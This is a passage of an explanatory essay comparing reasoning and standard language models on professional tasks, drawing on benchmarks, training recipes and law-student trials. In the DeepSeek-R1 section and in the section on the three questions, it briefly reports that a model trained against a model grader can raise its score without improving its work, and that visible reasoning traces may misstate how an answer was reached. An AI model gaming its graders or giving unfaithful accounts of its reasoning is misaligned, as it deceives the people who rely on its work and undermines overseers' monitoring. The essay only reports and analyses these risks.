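# Do reasoning models do professional work better than standard language models, and can their visible reasoning be trusted?

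## What reasoning models are and what they are compared with

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A standard model, which some papers call an "instruct" or "non-reasoning" model, starts its answer immediately. A reasoning model first works through the task in a long intermediate text, called the reasoning trace, and then writes its answer. Developers train models to do this, usually with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The gains in mathematics and programming have been very large. Researchers disagree about how much the extra text helps in law, medicine, finance and consulting, where few tasks have answers that a program could check.

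Writing out steps can help a model because it does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, and whatever it has already written becomes input for the next one. The steps therefore serve as a kind of working memory. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the best-known illustration. One problem is to find how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt gave only a question and its answer, a model answered 27. With an example that also showed the steps, the same model, without retraining, subtracted 20 from 23, added 6 to the remaining 3 and answered 9. Putting eight worked examples before the question more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

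Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out steps improved the model's score. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps, its score stayed near the baseline, and the same happened when it wrote the steps after the answer. The improvement evidently depended on writing meaningful steps before the answer, rather than on extra computation alone. On problems that take a single step, the gain was very small or negative.

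Today's traces are much longer than the one for the apple sum. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide for developers, gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response. Customers pay the same price for these tokens as for ordinary output. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, the model can use its trace to restate the question, try an approach, check an intermediate result and drop a path that fails. A model that answers in one pass can do this only in the answer itself.

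### Training on answers that a program can check

Reasoning models acquire their habits through training, whereas prompting draws out what a model can already do. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually full account of this training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. A program then compared each final answer with the known one, or ran the code against test cases, and gave a reward for a correct result. A second reward went to attempts that put the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, explains that the accuracy reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. This method is called reinforcement learning with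 verifiable rewards.

What the model learns from an attempt depends on how that attempt did against the other 15. Each one receives an "advantage":

advantage = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and the format reward is ignored, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The update makes the text of the right attempts more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable, with limits on how far the model may move in one step. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, they get the same reward and the problem provides no training signal. The method therefore needs problems that the model solves only some of the time, as well as a reliable checker.

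Over 10,400 such steps, the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew longer throughout, though the training did not reward length. The model increasingly went back over its own reasoning, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in these passages.

Two features of this recipe matter for professional work. First, the reward depends only on the final answer and the format, as Raschka points out, so nothing in it makes the trace a true account of how the model reached the answer. Second, the method needs a reliable checker, and Guo and colleagues concede that a dependable reward is hard to build for tasks such as writing. If another model does the grading, the model in training may find ways to raise its score without improving the work. Guo and colleagues did use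 model graders for general requests, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage, because they found that using them for longer could lead to this problem.

In R1's training, the stage of reinforcement learning aimed at reasoning raised the model's score on AIME, a math competition, from 59.0% to 74.0%. It had little effect on two benchmarks of user preference, raising AlpacaEval 2.0 from 50.1 to 55.8 and lowering ArenaHard from 77.0 to 73.2. Those two scores reached 87.6 and 92.3 only after further rounds that mixed in general writing and preference rewards. This is a single model from early 2025, and a preference benchmark is a poor stand-in for a legal memo. Still, the results give some support to the suspicion that skill learned on checkable problems does not by itself carry over to work that no program can check.

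### From prompting to effort settings

OpenAI announced o1, the next landmark after step-by-step prompting in 2022, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and, separately, with more computation when answering. Human raters preferred an early version, o1-preview, to the standard model GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks, so disagreement about open-ended work dates back to the first of these models. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025, with its recipe and a model that anyone could download. Developers then began to combine both ways of answering in one model, first with a thinking mode, which turns the reasoning phase on or off, and then with a reasoning effort setting, typically running from low to max. According to Microsoft's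 programming reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did no reasoning unless the user asked for it, while earlier reasoning models defaulted to medium effort and had no "none" setting. A study from that period that names the model but omits the setting may therefore have tested it with or without reasoning.

By late 2026 the leading models reason by default. Anthropic left thinking off by default in most of its Claude 4 models, from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8, but has turned it on by default in every model since Claude 5. Customers cannot turn it off on Claude Fable 5.2 or Opus 5.5. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* lists no "none" setting for reasoning on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna have one. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash default to the high thinking level on Google Cloud.

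Many models that reason by default adjust how much they reason to the request, so they do not reason every time. The programmer Simon Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. In *Claude Fable 5.1 made me a really nice animated pelican*, Willison (2026) tried this request at all five of the model's effort levels. The response used 1,998 tokens and cost ten cents at low effort, compared with 65,927 tokens and $3.30 at max. The model appeared to skip reasoning altogether at low and medium.

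In 2024, "standard model" meant a different product from the reasoning model, such as GPT-4o. It now often means the same model with its reasoning turned off or down, and buyers are usually choosing how much reasoning to pay for.

### Four comparisons

Studies that claim to compare reasoning models with standard ones have made four different kinds of comparison, which explains much of the apparent conflict between their findings.

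Many comparisons set a reasoning model against a *different model*. In 2024, for example, OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o on AIME problems, and o1 solved 74% while GPT-4o solved 12%. Such a comparison can show which product does better on a task, but not how much of the gap comes from reasoning, because the models may also differ in size, age, training data and other respects.

A *sibling comparison* uses two separately trained models of the same family and size, one trained to reason and one to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are such a pair, both built on DeepSeek-V3-Base. Comparing siblings can show how two courses of training change the same starting model, but it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of other differences in training. Guo and colleagues found no huge improvement of R1 over V3 on software engineering benchmarks, which they attribute to doing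 little reinforcement learning on such tasks because each attempt takes long to evaluate. This finding is about R1's training and doesn't establish a limit on reasoning itself.

In a *same-weights comparison*, the researcher tests one model with its reasoning on and off and changes nothing else. This can show what the reasoning phase adds to that model, provided that the "off" setting fully disables it. It doesn't show whether a model trained from the start to answer directly would do better than a reasoning model with its reasoning turned off.

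The testing firm Artificial Analysis has made this comparison for GPT-6 Astra. Its Intelligence Index combines ten evaluations that cover office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)* gives the model 45 points without reasoning, and on the same version of the index Artificial Analysis (2026) gives it 53 at maximum effort. Eight points, then, for the reasoning phase. The other non-reasoning models in its comparison group had a median of 7. Anyone who set Astra at full effort against a typical member of that group would see a gap of 46 points and might credit all of it to reasoning. (Astra without reasoning is of scientific interest only, given that OpenAI's public settings do not include it.)

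The last of the four varies the *effort level* and keeps the reasoning on throughout. It can show what the next increment of reasoning buys, but it has nothing to say about a model that does not reason. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* has the figures for all five levels:

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens for the whole index (millions) | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
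| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 6.6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 | 8.0 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 9.4 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 19.2 |

These scores come from a later version of the index, so the 43 at low effort cannot be meaningfully compared with the 45 without reasoning. Going from low to medium effort adds nine points and uses about 8 million more tokens, while going from high to max adds two points and uses almost 29 million more. When Astra came out in September 2026, the cost per task ranged from $0.82 at low to $3.26 at max. Whether the last two points are worth having depends on the task, so a tax adviser or a hospital cannot decide from an average over ten evaluations.

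### What makes professional work messy

A competition problem has a clear question, one right answer, and all the information needed to reach it. Professional tasks often have incomplete instructions, conflicting records, or no single right answer. Sometimes the client has asked the wrong question or left out a more important one.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark whose tax edition came out on 27 October 2026, includes the case of Anna, who moved out of her condominium in August 2024 and plans to sell it. She wants to know whether closing in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. American homeowners can exclude up to $250,000 of gain from tax if they lived in the home for at least two of the five years before the sale. An AI agent correctly concluded that either date would satisfy this rule. It did not mention that the five-year window moves with the sale date.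 From about the end of August 2027, the window would contain less than two years of residence, and Anna could lose the exclusion if the sale slipped past that point. A competent adviser would have told her this without being asked.

Surge AI ran the task five times on each of two models. OpenAI's Astra overlooked the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus caught it every time. Both belong to model lines that now reason by default, so having a reasoning phase does not explain the difference. Neither the law nor the arithmetic was difficult, and Astra applied the residence rule correctly to both dates but went no further.

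Other assignments have messy records. In one, the owner of a company that services industrial silos believes it operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log in the files shows its crews working in five states, which affects where it owes tax. The 50 assignments come with 1,789 files, including a photograph of a handwritten receipt, and the median assignment has 30. Tax specialists wrote the tasks and a rubric for each, which is a list of criteria for grading an open-ended answer. Surge AI has a commercial interest in the outcome because it sells training data to AI developers, and a test on which the best models do badly also advertises the need for more data. The headline scores therefore call for some care, since Surge AI chose both the tasks and the pass mark, but this is no reason to doubt the condominium case, which anyone can check against the residence rule.

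### Three questions that often run together

People who argue over whether reasoning models are "good at professional work" are usually asking one of three questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Determining whether reasoning models do better than standard ones requires one of the four comparisons. The case of Anna's condominium cannot be used to determine this because it involved no standard model.

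Reasoning models can also be judged by whether their work meets a professional's standard. In the tax benchmark, an attempt passes if it satisfies at least 95% of the rubric's criteria. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of the time, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 9.6%. A lower pass mark would have given higher figures. A model could easily have twice the pass rate of its standard counterpart and still fail four assignments out of five, and a firm deciding whether to let it work unsupervised would care mainly about the failures.

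A trace can misrepresent how a model reached its answer even when the answer is right, and an accurate trace can still end in a wrong answer. Customers also can't check the traces of many commercial models because they never see them. Anthropic returns at most a summary written by a different model, and for its recent models it provides the summary only if the developer requests it. OpenAI has hidden the raw text from users since o1, and in 2024 it gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. It also argued that the hidden text would let it monitor what its models were doing, assuming the text was "faithful and legible".

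## The case that reasoning models do professional work better

People who expect reasoning models to do professional work better start from the fact that such work usually consists of many steps that depend on one another, so an early mistake spoils what follows. An accountant closing a company's monthly books, for example, has to find the right figure in the right file, adjust it, and carry it into a total that later entries build on.

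The benefit of a model checking its own work could be too small to notice in a quiz but large in a day's work. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that a model gets each one right 95% of the time, and that a single error ruins the result. If errors are independent, the model completes the whole task 0.95^20 of the time, or about 36%. If it reviews its work and catches half of its errors, it gets each step right 97.5% of the time and completes the task about 60% of the time. On a task with only one step, the same review would add just 2.5 percentage points. This example is simplified, since errors in real work cluster and many do little harm.

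A reasoning trace gives a model room to plan the job and do this reviewing before the client sees anything, and training may also supply the habit of doing so, as it did with DeepSeek's model. Checking a proof for errors is somewhat like checking a spreadsheet, and on this view the benefit was just easiest to measure in mathematics. If that is right, a model should do better professional work when it reasons more, and it should gain most on work with many tightly linked steps. At least one recent result fits this view very well. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's strict pass rate rose from 23.6% at low reasoning effort to 55.0% at high.

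### Varying the reasoning

Arguing from precedent is a good test of reasoning models because each step uses the result of the one before. A lawyer who faces an unfavourable precedent looks for a difference between it and their own case that is important enough to justify another outcome. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2026) turns this search into a formal exercise about trade secrets. Each case is a short list of facts that each favour one side, and a chart links the facts to broader legal concerns.

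Suppose the owner of a secret formula won the earlier case partly because her employees had signed confidentiality agreements, but the owner in the current case has no such agreements. The opposing lawyer can emphasise this difference if nothing else shows that the current owner protected the formula. If he kept it in a safe, his own lawyer can downplay the difference, because the safe is also evidence that he protected it. One fact may bear on several concerns, so lawyers can sometimes both emphasise and downplay the same difference. A difference counts as significant only if a lawyer can emphasise it and nobody can downplay it.

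The models had three tasks of increasing difficulty: list the differences between two cases, decide whether a lawyer could emphasise or downplay a given difference, and list every significant difference and no others. A program applied the rules to work out the correct answers to 253 instances of each task. The models included two versions of Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, one trained to reason and one to answer directly.

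| Task | Qwen3, reasoning version | Qwen3, standard version |
|---|---|---|
| List the differences | 100% | 100% |
| Judge one difference | 78.7% | 30.0% |
| List all significant differences | 34.0% | 0% |

The second task has two yes-or-no questions, so there are four possible answers and random guessing would score 25%. The standard version did only slightly better than that. Both versions were perfect on the first task, which only requires comparing two lists. The gap between them appeared once one step had to build on another, as the argument implies it should.

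Zhang and colleagues also read the traces of two reasoning models on one instance of the hardest task. Qwen3 restated the definitions several times and checked the differences against the chart one by one. The trace of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was much shorter. The model missed a fact in the precedent that supported the same legal issue by another route, and wrongly listed a difference as significant. One instance is weak evidence, but checking the chart again would have caught this error.

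This is a sibling comparison, so it does not isolate the reasoning phase, but a gap of 49 points is hard to put down to incidental differences in training. It is less clear how far the result applies to legal practice. A generator produced the cases, every case had exactly four facts, and each question had one right answer. In an actual dispute, a lawyer spends much of the time establishing the facts and working out which of them matter. The test supports only the narrower claim that a reasoning model can be far better at solving a dispute once someone has reduced it to a formal problem.

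Longer traces did not always go with better answers. GPT-5 scored 92.1% on the second task using a third as many tokens as Qwen3, and its wrong answers averaged 4,456 tokens, compared with 3,081 for its right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models fall into unproductive loops. But hard instances would produce the same pattern, because models spend longer on them and fail them more often, so the token counts do not show that GPT-5 would have done better by stopping earlier.

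A cleaner comparison on legal material found a much smaller gain. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, collected 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal queries and asked models to pick the better answer in each pair. Human annotators had confirmed which one it was. For models with a thinking mode, the researchers switched it on and off and kept the other settings fixed:

| Model | Thinking on | Thinking off | Difference |
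|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 86.2% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.0% | 82.3% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 77.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 76.6% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.9% | 73.1% | +1.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually helps, and four of the five models improved with it. Claude Opus 4.7, however, improved by only about nine pairs out of 1,331. On the 124 pairs that involved drafting documents such as indictments and defence pleadings, three models did better with thinking and two did worse. Giving Opus a reference answer to compare against raised its score by five points, so a lack of legal knowledge evidently limited it more than a lack of thinking time.

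Someone who favours reasoning models can reply that choosing between two finished answers involves few dependent steps, so there was little reason to expect much benefit here. Judging a pleading is also a different skill from writing one. This reply is reasonable, but anyone who makes it can no longer claim that reasoning improves all legal work.

### Assignments that take a day

OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) asks models to produce the kind of document a client pays for, which neither legal test did. The researchers recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own work. The full set has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, financial analysts and film editors. The average task takes an expert about seven hours. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks.

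For each of these 220 tasks, experts from the relevant occupation received the request, any reference files and unlabelled work by people and models. They ranked the work by how well it met the request, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable styles, and Grok, for instance, occasionally referred to itself by name.

Patwardhan and colleagues also ran o3 and GPT-5, two of OpenAI's reasoning models from 2025, at low, medium and high effort. In the revised version of their paper, they report that extra effort improved performance by up to 4.3 percentage points for o3 and up to 6.1 for GPT-5. Since only the effort changed, the experiment isolates the value of additional reasoning, at least on tasks whose instructions spell out nearly everything. It doesn't show how much reasoning adds in total, because both models already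 reason at low effort.

For the plots in the paper, three human experts graded each of three attempts at every task, giving nine comparisons per task and model. Patwardhan and colleagues do not specify who graded the effort runs. This matters because they had also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with human experts 66% of the time, close to the 71% agreement between experts, but it agreed less often on work by OpenAI's own more capable models.

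A better prompt helped about as much as the extra effort. Many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, including black squares in more than half of its PDF files. The researchers prompted the model to check its work thoroughly, for example by turning each page into an image and looking at it. It then inspected its work visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by five points. This supports the claim that checking improves professional work, but it also suggests that a reasoning model may skip an obvious check unless asked to do it.

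OpenAI has a financial interest in these findings because it sells both models and charges for reasoning tokens, so it earns more when customers choose a higher reasoning effort. However, the paper ranks a competitor's model first. The experts judged 47.6% of the deliverables by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 to be at least as good as the human expert's.

### Reasoning models against their predecessors

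The gaps are much larger between reasoning models and the standard models that came before them. In GDPval, GPT-4o produced better work than the human expert in 12.5% of comparisons, while o4-mini (a small reasoning model) did so in 29.1%, o3 in 35.2% and GPT-5 in 39.0%. All four had web search and a tool for running code, so access to those tools does not explain the differences.

Patwardhan and colleagues worked out what such win rates mean for someone who tries a model once, reviews the result and does the job personally if it is not good enough:

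expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time to do the job unaided

On average, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, which the model produced in only a few minutes. With GPT-4o the expected time is about 464 minutes, so an expert would have lost about an hour by using it. The expected time is about 373 minutes with o3 and 360 with GPT-5. The break-even win rate is roughly 27%, and of these four models only the three reasoning models exceeded it. The calculation leaves out the harm from a disastrous mistake. Experts who examined GPT-5's losing work rated about 3% of it catastrophic, meaning it would have been harmful or dangerously wrong if someone had used it.

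Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made tasks and data to AI developers, found an even steeper rise in accounting. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the company hired 12 licensed accountants with about five and a half years' experience on average. They worked through four month-end closes, searching a company's files for the right numbers, doing the calculations and delivering a table of results. Most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours, and the accountants scored about 37% on average. GPT-4o scored close to zero on the same tasks. In spring 2025, o3 became the first model to beat the accountants' average, and GPT-5 later reached about 69%. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes.

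The tasks fit the argument about dependent steps almost too well, because their writers originally designed them to defeat AI models and filled them with easily missed requirements that build on one another. A single overlooked number could ruin a score, and the writers expected a junior accountant to get only 30%. Barton acknowledges that models are best at following detailed instructions through a pile of files, and that the study left out client communication, colleagues to ask and knowledge of the company. The 37% is also a rough figure, since it comes from 12 people and four tasks. Mercor has an interest in the article's later point that good benchmark tasks can now take many experts tens of hours to build, because such work is its business.

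GDPval and the accounting study both compare o3 with GPT-4o, but neither isolates the effect of reasoning. OpenAI released the two models almost a year apart, and they differ in training data and much else besides the reasoning phase. In the effort experiment, going from low to high effort gained o3 at most 4.3 points, while its lead over GPT-4o was almost 23. The remaining 18 or so points must come partly from the reasoning that o3 does even at low effort and partly from other improvements, but these numbers don't show how much each contributed.

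Defenders of reasoning models can reply that reinforcement learning on hard problems is a large part of what separates o3 from GPT-4o, so counting only the trace's contribution would understate what the new training method achieved. This is a fair point for a firm choosing between two products, since it buys the whole model. A firm deciding how much reasoning to buy from a 2026 model learns little from it. Models have also improved a great deal since o3, and the best one in a 2026 conference poster for *GDPval* matched or beat the experts roughly 74% of the time.

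In medicine the gaps over earlier models depend heavily on the task. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science*, tested o1-preview on five kinds of written case and compared it with GPT-4 and with hundreds of doctors. Most of the figures for GPT-4 and the doctors came from earlier studies that had used the same cases. Four of the comparisons had these results:

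| Test | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Doctors without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or very close diagnosis, 70 difficult published cases | 88.6% | 72.9% | no figure for these cases |
| Perfect score for written clinical reasoning, 20 teaching cases | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (senior doctors) |
| Decisions on next steps in care, 5 cases, median score | 89% | 42% | 34% |
| Diagnosis, 6 unpublished cases, median score | 97% | 92% | 74% |

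o1-preview's largest gain over GPT-4 was in deciding what to do next for a patient, where it scored an estimated 41 points higher. The test used only five cases, but even the low end of the 95% confidence interval is almost 29 points. Managing a patient involves weighing one decision against the next, so this is roughly where reasoning should help if the argument is right. On the six unpublished diagnostic cases, the two models did not differ significantly, though GPT-4 already scored high enough to leave little room for improvement. o1-preview was also not significantly better at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, or clearly better overall at estimating the probability of a disease. Brodeur and colleagues list these uneven gains among the study's limitations.

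The same study also included a test on unedited records from 76 cases in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The researchers asked the full o1 model, GPT-4o and two senior doctors for possible diagnoses at three points: on arrival, after the emergency doctor's examination and on admission to a ward. Two other doctors graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. When asked to guess the source, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

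On arrival, when the records contain the least information, o1 named the exact or a very close diagnosis in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two doctors. By admission the gap had narrowed, with o1 at 81.6% and the doctors at 78.9% and 69.7%. o1 also did better than GPT-4o overall. This comparison is more persuasive than those with GPT-4 because both models worked from the same records and were graded by the same people. But they are still different models, and Brodeur and colleagues did not test o1 with less reasoning. They also call the emergency test a proof of concept, because emergency doctors spend much of their effort deciding who needs care first and where to send patients, which a list of diagnoses does not settle.

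### Law students with and without a model

Most professionals who use AI draft with it, correct its output and put their own names on the result, so a model that works well alone might still add little to what they produce. Two randomized trials with American law students provide evidence on this, one from before reasoning models appeared and one from just after.

In the summer of 2023, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz gave 60 University of Minnesota students four tasks typical of a junior lawyer: drafting a complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo (*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). After several hours of training in how to use GPT-4, the students did each task either with it or without AI, and the researchers graded the work blind. On a four-point grading scale, GPT-4 changed the average quality by +0.17, +0.24, +0.07 and −0.07 respectively,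 all less than the step from a B to a B-plus. It reduced the time the students took by 12% to 32%, depending on the task.

A second trial, involving some of the same researchers, tested two newer kinds of tool. Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan's law school magazine, reports that 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each completed six tasks, two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, a legal research tool that retrieves source material for the model to draw on. The researchers assigned the tools at random. This time both tools improved the quality of work in four of the six assignments, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

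Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, call this a marked contrast with the research on GPT-4. They found productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six tasks, and the tools did particularly well on complex work such as writing a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. (An earlier abstract of the paper gave a range of 34% to 140% for o1-preview, so the exact figures depend on the version.) The reasoning model also deepened the students' analysis. These results are consistent with the idea that reasoning helps a model with long, connected arguments, and they come from a randomised experiment with realistic tasks.

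Yet the trial cannot show that reasoning was responsible, because no student worked with a standard model such as GPT-4o. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), lists three conditions: o1-preview, Vincent AI and no AI. The comparison with GPT-4 therefore relies on a separate experiment with different students and tasks, and any difference could also reflect more than a year of general progress in AI or whatever students had learned about using it in that time.

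The trial also tested Vincent AI, as an example of retrieval rather than reasoning, and it too improved quality in four of the six assignments. Something other than a long reasoning trace can evidently raise the quality of students' work above what GPT-4 achieved in 2023. Students who used Vincent AI also produced about as many hallucinations, such as invented cases or facts, as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced some. Without a source to check against, a model can cite a case that does not exist even if it checks its reasoning carefully.

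A further trial, which Midwest Frontier AI dates to April 2026, involved about 100 second- and third-year law students. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI improved their overall performance by nearly 60%. The newer tools also produced better work than earlier models had. This comparison, too, is between generations of tools, so the gain may come from longer reasoning, other improvements made in those years, or both.

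## The case that the advantage is small or missing

The largest gaps in favour of reasoning models come either from comparisons with older products, such as o3 against GPT-4o, or from formal exercises with one right answer. Sceptics object that neither shows what reasoning adds to ordinary professional work. To measure that, a researcher has to take a realistic task and change little except the reasoning. When researchers did this with models from 2025, reasoning usually raised scores by a few percentage points, sometimes made no difference and occasionally lowered them, and it made answers slower and more expensive.

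A good reason to expect a small advantage is that a longer trace lets a model do more with the information it has but adds nothing new. If the client's file lacks a figure, or the model never learned a rule, further reasoning will not supply it, though it may help the model notice the gap. Competition problems contain everything needed to solve them, so a sceptic can accept that reasoning made models much better at competition mathematics and still expect little from it in a bank or a hospital. On this view, better documents or specialist training should help a model more than extra time to think.

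### Reports graded against experts' criteria

Much of the sceptics' best evidence comes from *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Thirty-eight specialists in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting wrote 80 tasks like those they might give a junior colleague. Most require a report of several pages. One finance task asks for an investment memo on an organisation that raises money for vaccines on the capital markets, and on whether other causes could use the same method.

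For each task, the specialist also wrote a rubric of about 15 to 60 criteria and weighted each from 1 to 4 by importance. The vaccine memo, for instance, earns credit for stating that a breach of the body's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. The specialists spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and were not allowed to use language models.

Wang and colleagues used the 40 tasks they had set aside for public release. They gave each model the relevant documents, ran every task 16 times, and had another model, gpt-oss-120b, decide whether each report met each criterion. A model's score is the weighted share of criteria that its reports satisfied. Four of the models had a thinking mode:

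| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on | Overall change | Change in chemistry | Change in finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 46.6 | 49.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.5 | 55.8 | +2.3 | +2.9 | +1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8 | 57.6 | +0.8 | +2.4 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 53.5 | 53.8 | +0.3 | +3.9 | −1.9 |

Wang and colleagues write that the largest overall gain was 2.3 points, but their results table shows 2.8 for Flash-Lite. Thinking roughly doubled the cost of three of the models and raised Claude's by about half. With thinking, all four models did better in chemistry, while in finance two improved slightly and two got worse.

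Scores varied by about a point from one run to the next. With 16 runs per setting, chance could easily explain DeepSeek's gain but is unlikely to explain Claude's or Flash-Lite's, so thinking did help some models a little on these 40 tasks. The automatic grader adds some uncertainty, because its scores were off by 0.7 to 1.3 points on three models whose reports specialists had also graded by hand, which is as much as some of the gains. But an error that affected both settings equally would not change the gains. NVIDIA has no obvious motive to play down reasoning, since models that write more need more of its chips.

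Access to the documents affected scores far more than the thinking mode did. When Wang and colleagues withheld the documents, o3's score fell from 61.4 to 52.0 and o4-mini's from 58.2 to 46.3. In finance, the two models lost 17.5 and 21 points. Their responses often requested the missing figures instead of giving an answer, which was reasonable. This fits the sceptics' prediction well. But both are reasoning models, so the experiment doesn't show whether a standard model would have gained as much from the same documents.

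### What GPT-5 gained from more effort

Wang and colleagues also ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort. At minimal effort it wrote about 2,300 tokens per task, and most of those were the report itself, so the top row shows how the model performs with almost no reasoning.

| Effort | Overall | Physics | Chemistry | Finance | Consulting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 61.1 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 61.1 | 75.0 | $33 |
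| Low | 62.9 | 47.4 | 65.9 | 60.4 | 77.7 | $50 |
| Medium | 65.2 | 49.9 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 78.0 | $82 |
| High | 65.9 | 49.3 | 70.6 | 63.7 | 80.0 | $112 |

Going from minimal to high effort added 4.8 points and more than tripled the cost. The overall score is the average of the four fields, so it is easy to see where the gain came from:

(13.8 in chemistry + 5.0 in consulting + 2.6 in finance − 2.3 in physics) ÷ 4 = 4.8

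Chemistry supplied nearly three quarters of it. Without chemistry, the average gain over the other three fields is only 1.8 points.

Some of the chemistry tasks look much like examination problems. One requires calculating how much sodium hydroxide will bring a mixture of two acids to a given point, and the rubric accepts only answers within a narrow range. The physics tasks also call for long calculations, but GPT-5 did slightly worse on them at high effort than at minimal, so the results don't show that reasoning helps mainly with calculation. With only about ten tasks in each field, a few unusual ones could account for the difference between chemistry and physics.

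The consulting results support the sceptics less. The $112 bill for 640 reports at high effort works out to about 18 cents each, compared with 5 cents at minimal effort. A five-point gain is worth that extra cost, even if it only means a slightly better draft of work that takes a consultant hours. The last step up in effort, from medium to high, is harder to justify because it raised the bill by about a third and the overall score by 0.7 points.

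Comparing two products doesn't show how much of the gap between them comes from reasoning, but these figures help estimate it. GPT-4.1, a standard model, scored 56.8 on the same tasks, 9.1 points below GPT-5 at high effort. However, GPT-5 was already 4.3 points ahead at minimal effort, when it hardly reasoned at all. So roughly half of the gap comes from reasoning, and the rest from other differences between the two models.

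Wang and colleagues separately tested reviewing, another part of professional work, by having models judge whether a report met a given criterion. They scored each model on its agreement with human specialists, minus a penalty for favouring particular models' reports. GPT-5 improved from 71.9 at minimal effort to 76.3 at low effort, then stayed level, with 76.7 at medium and 76.0 at high. Thinking mode added 0.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and almost five for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In several models, greater effort improved agreement with the specialists but also increased the bias towards certain models' reports.

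### When the standard sibling wins

ProfBench also included two Qwen3 models, each in a standard and a reasoning version. At 30 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the standard version beat the reasoning version 49.3 to 44.6. It scored higher in all four fields and cost less than half as much to run.

The larger pair, with 235 billion parameters, practically tied: the standard version scored 54.2 and the reasoning version 54.0. The reasoning version led by 5.6 points in chemistry but trailed by 3.4 in finance and 2.3 in consulting. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B had led by 49 points on one task in the trade-secrets exercise, but that lead disappeared when the models had to turn documents into a report. Sceptics can fairly say that the gap in the formal exercise was a poor guide to this kind of work.

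Wang and colleagues suggest that the standard version in the smaller pair may have won because its reports were more than twice as long, so the result does not prove that reasoning does harm. In their tests, turning thinking on within a single model never lowered the overall score.

### Finding and labelling passages

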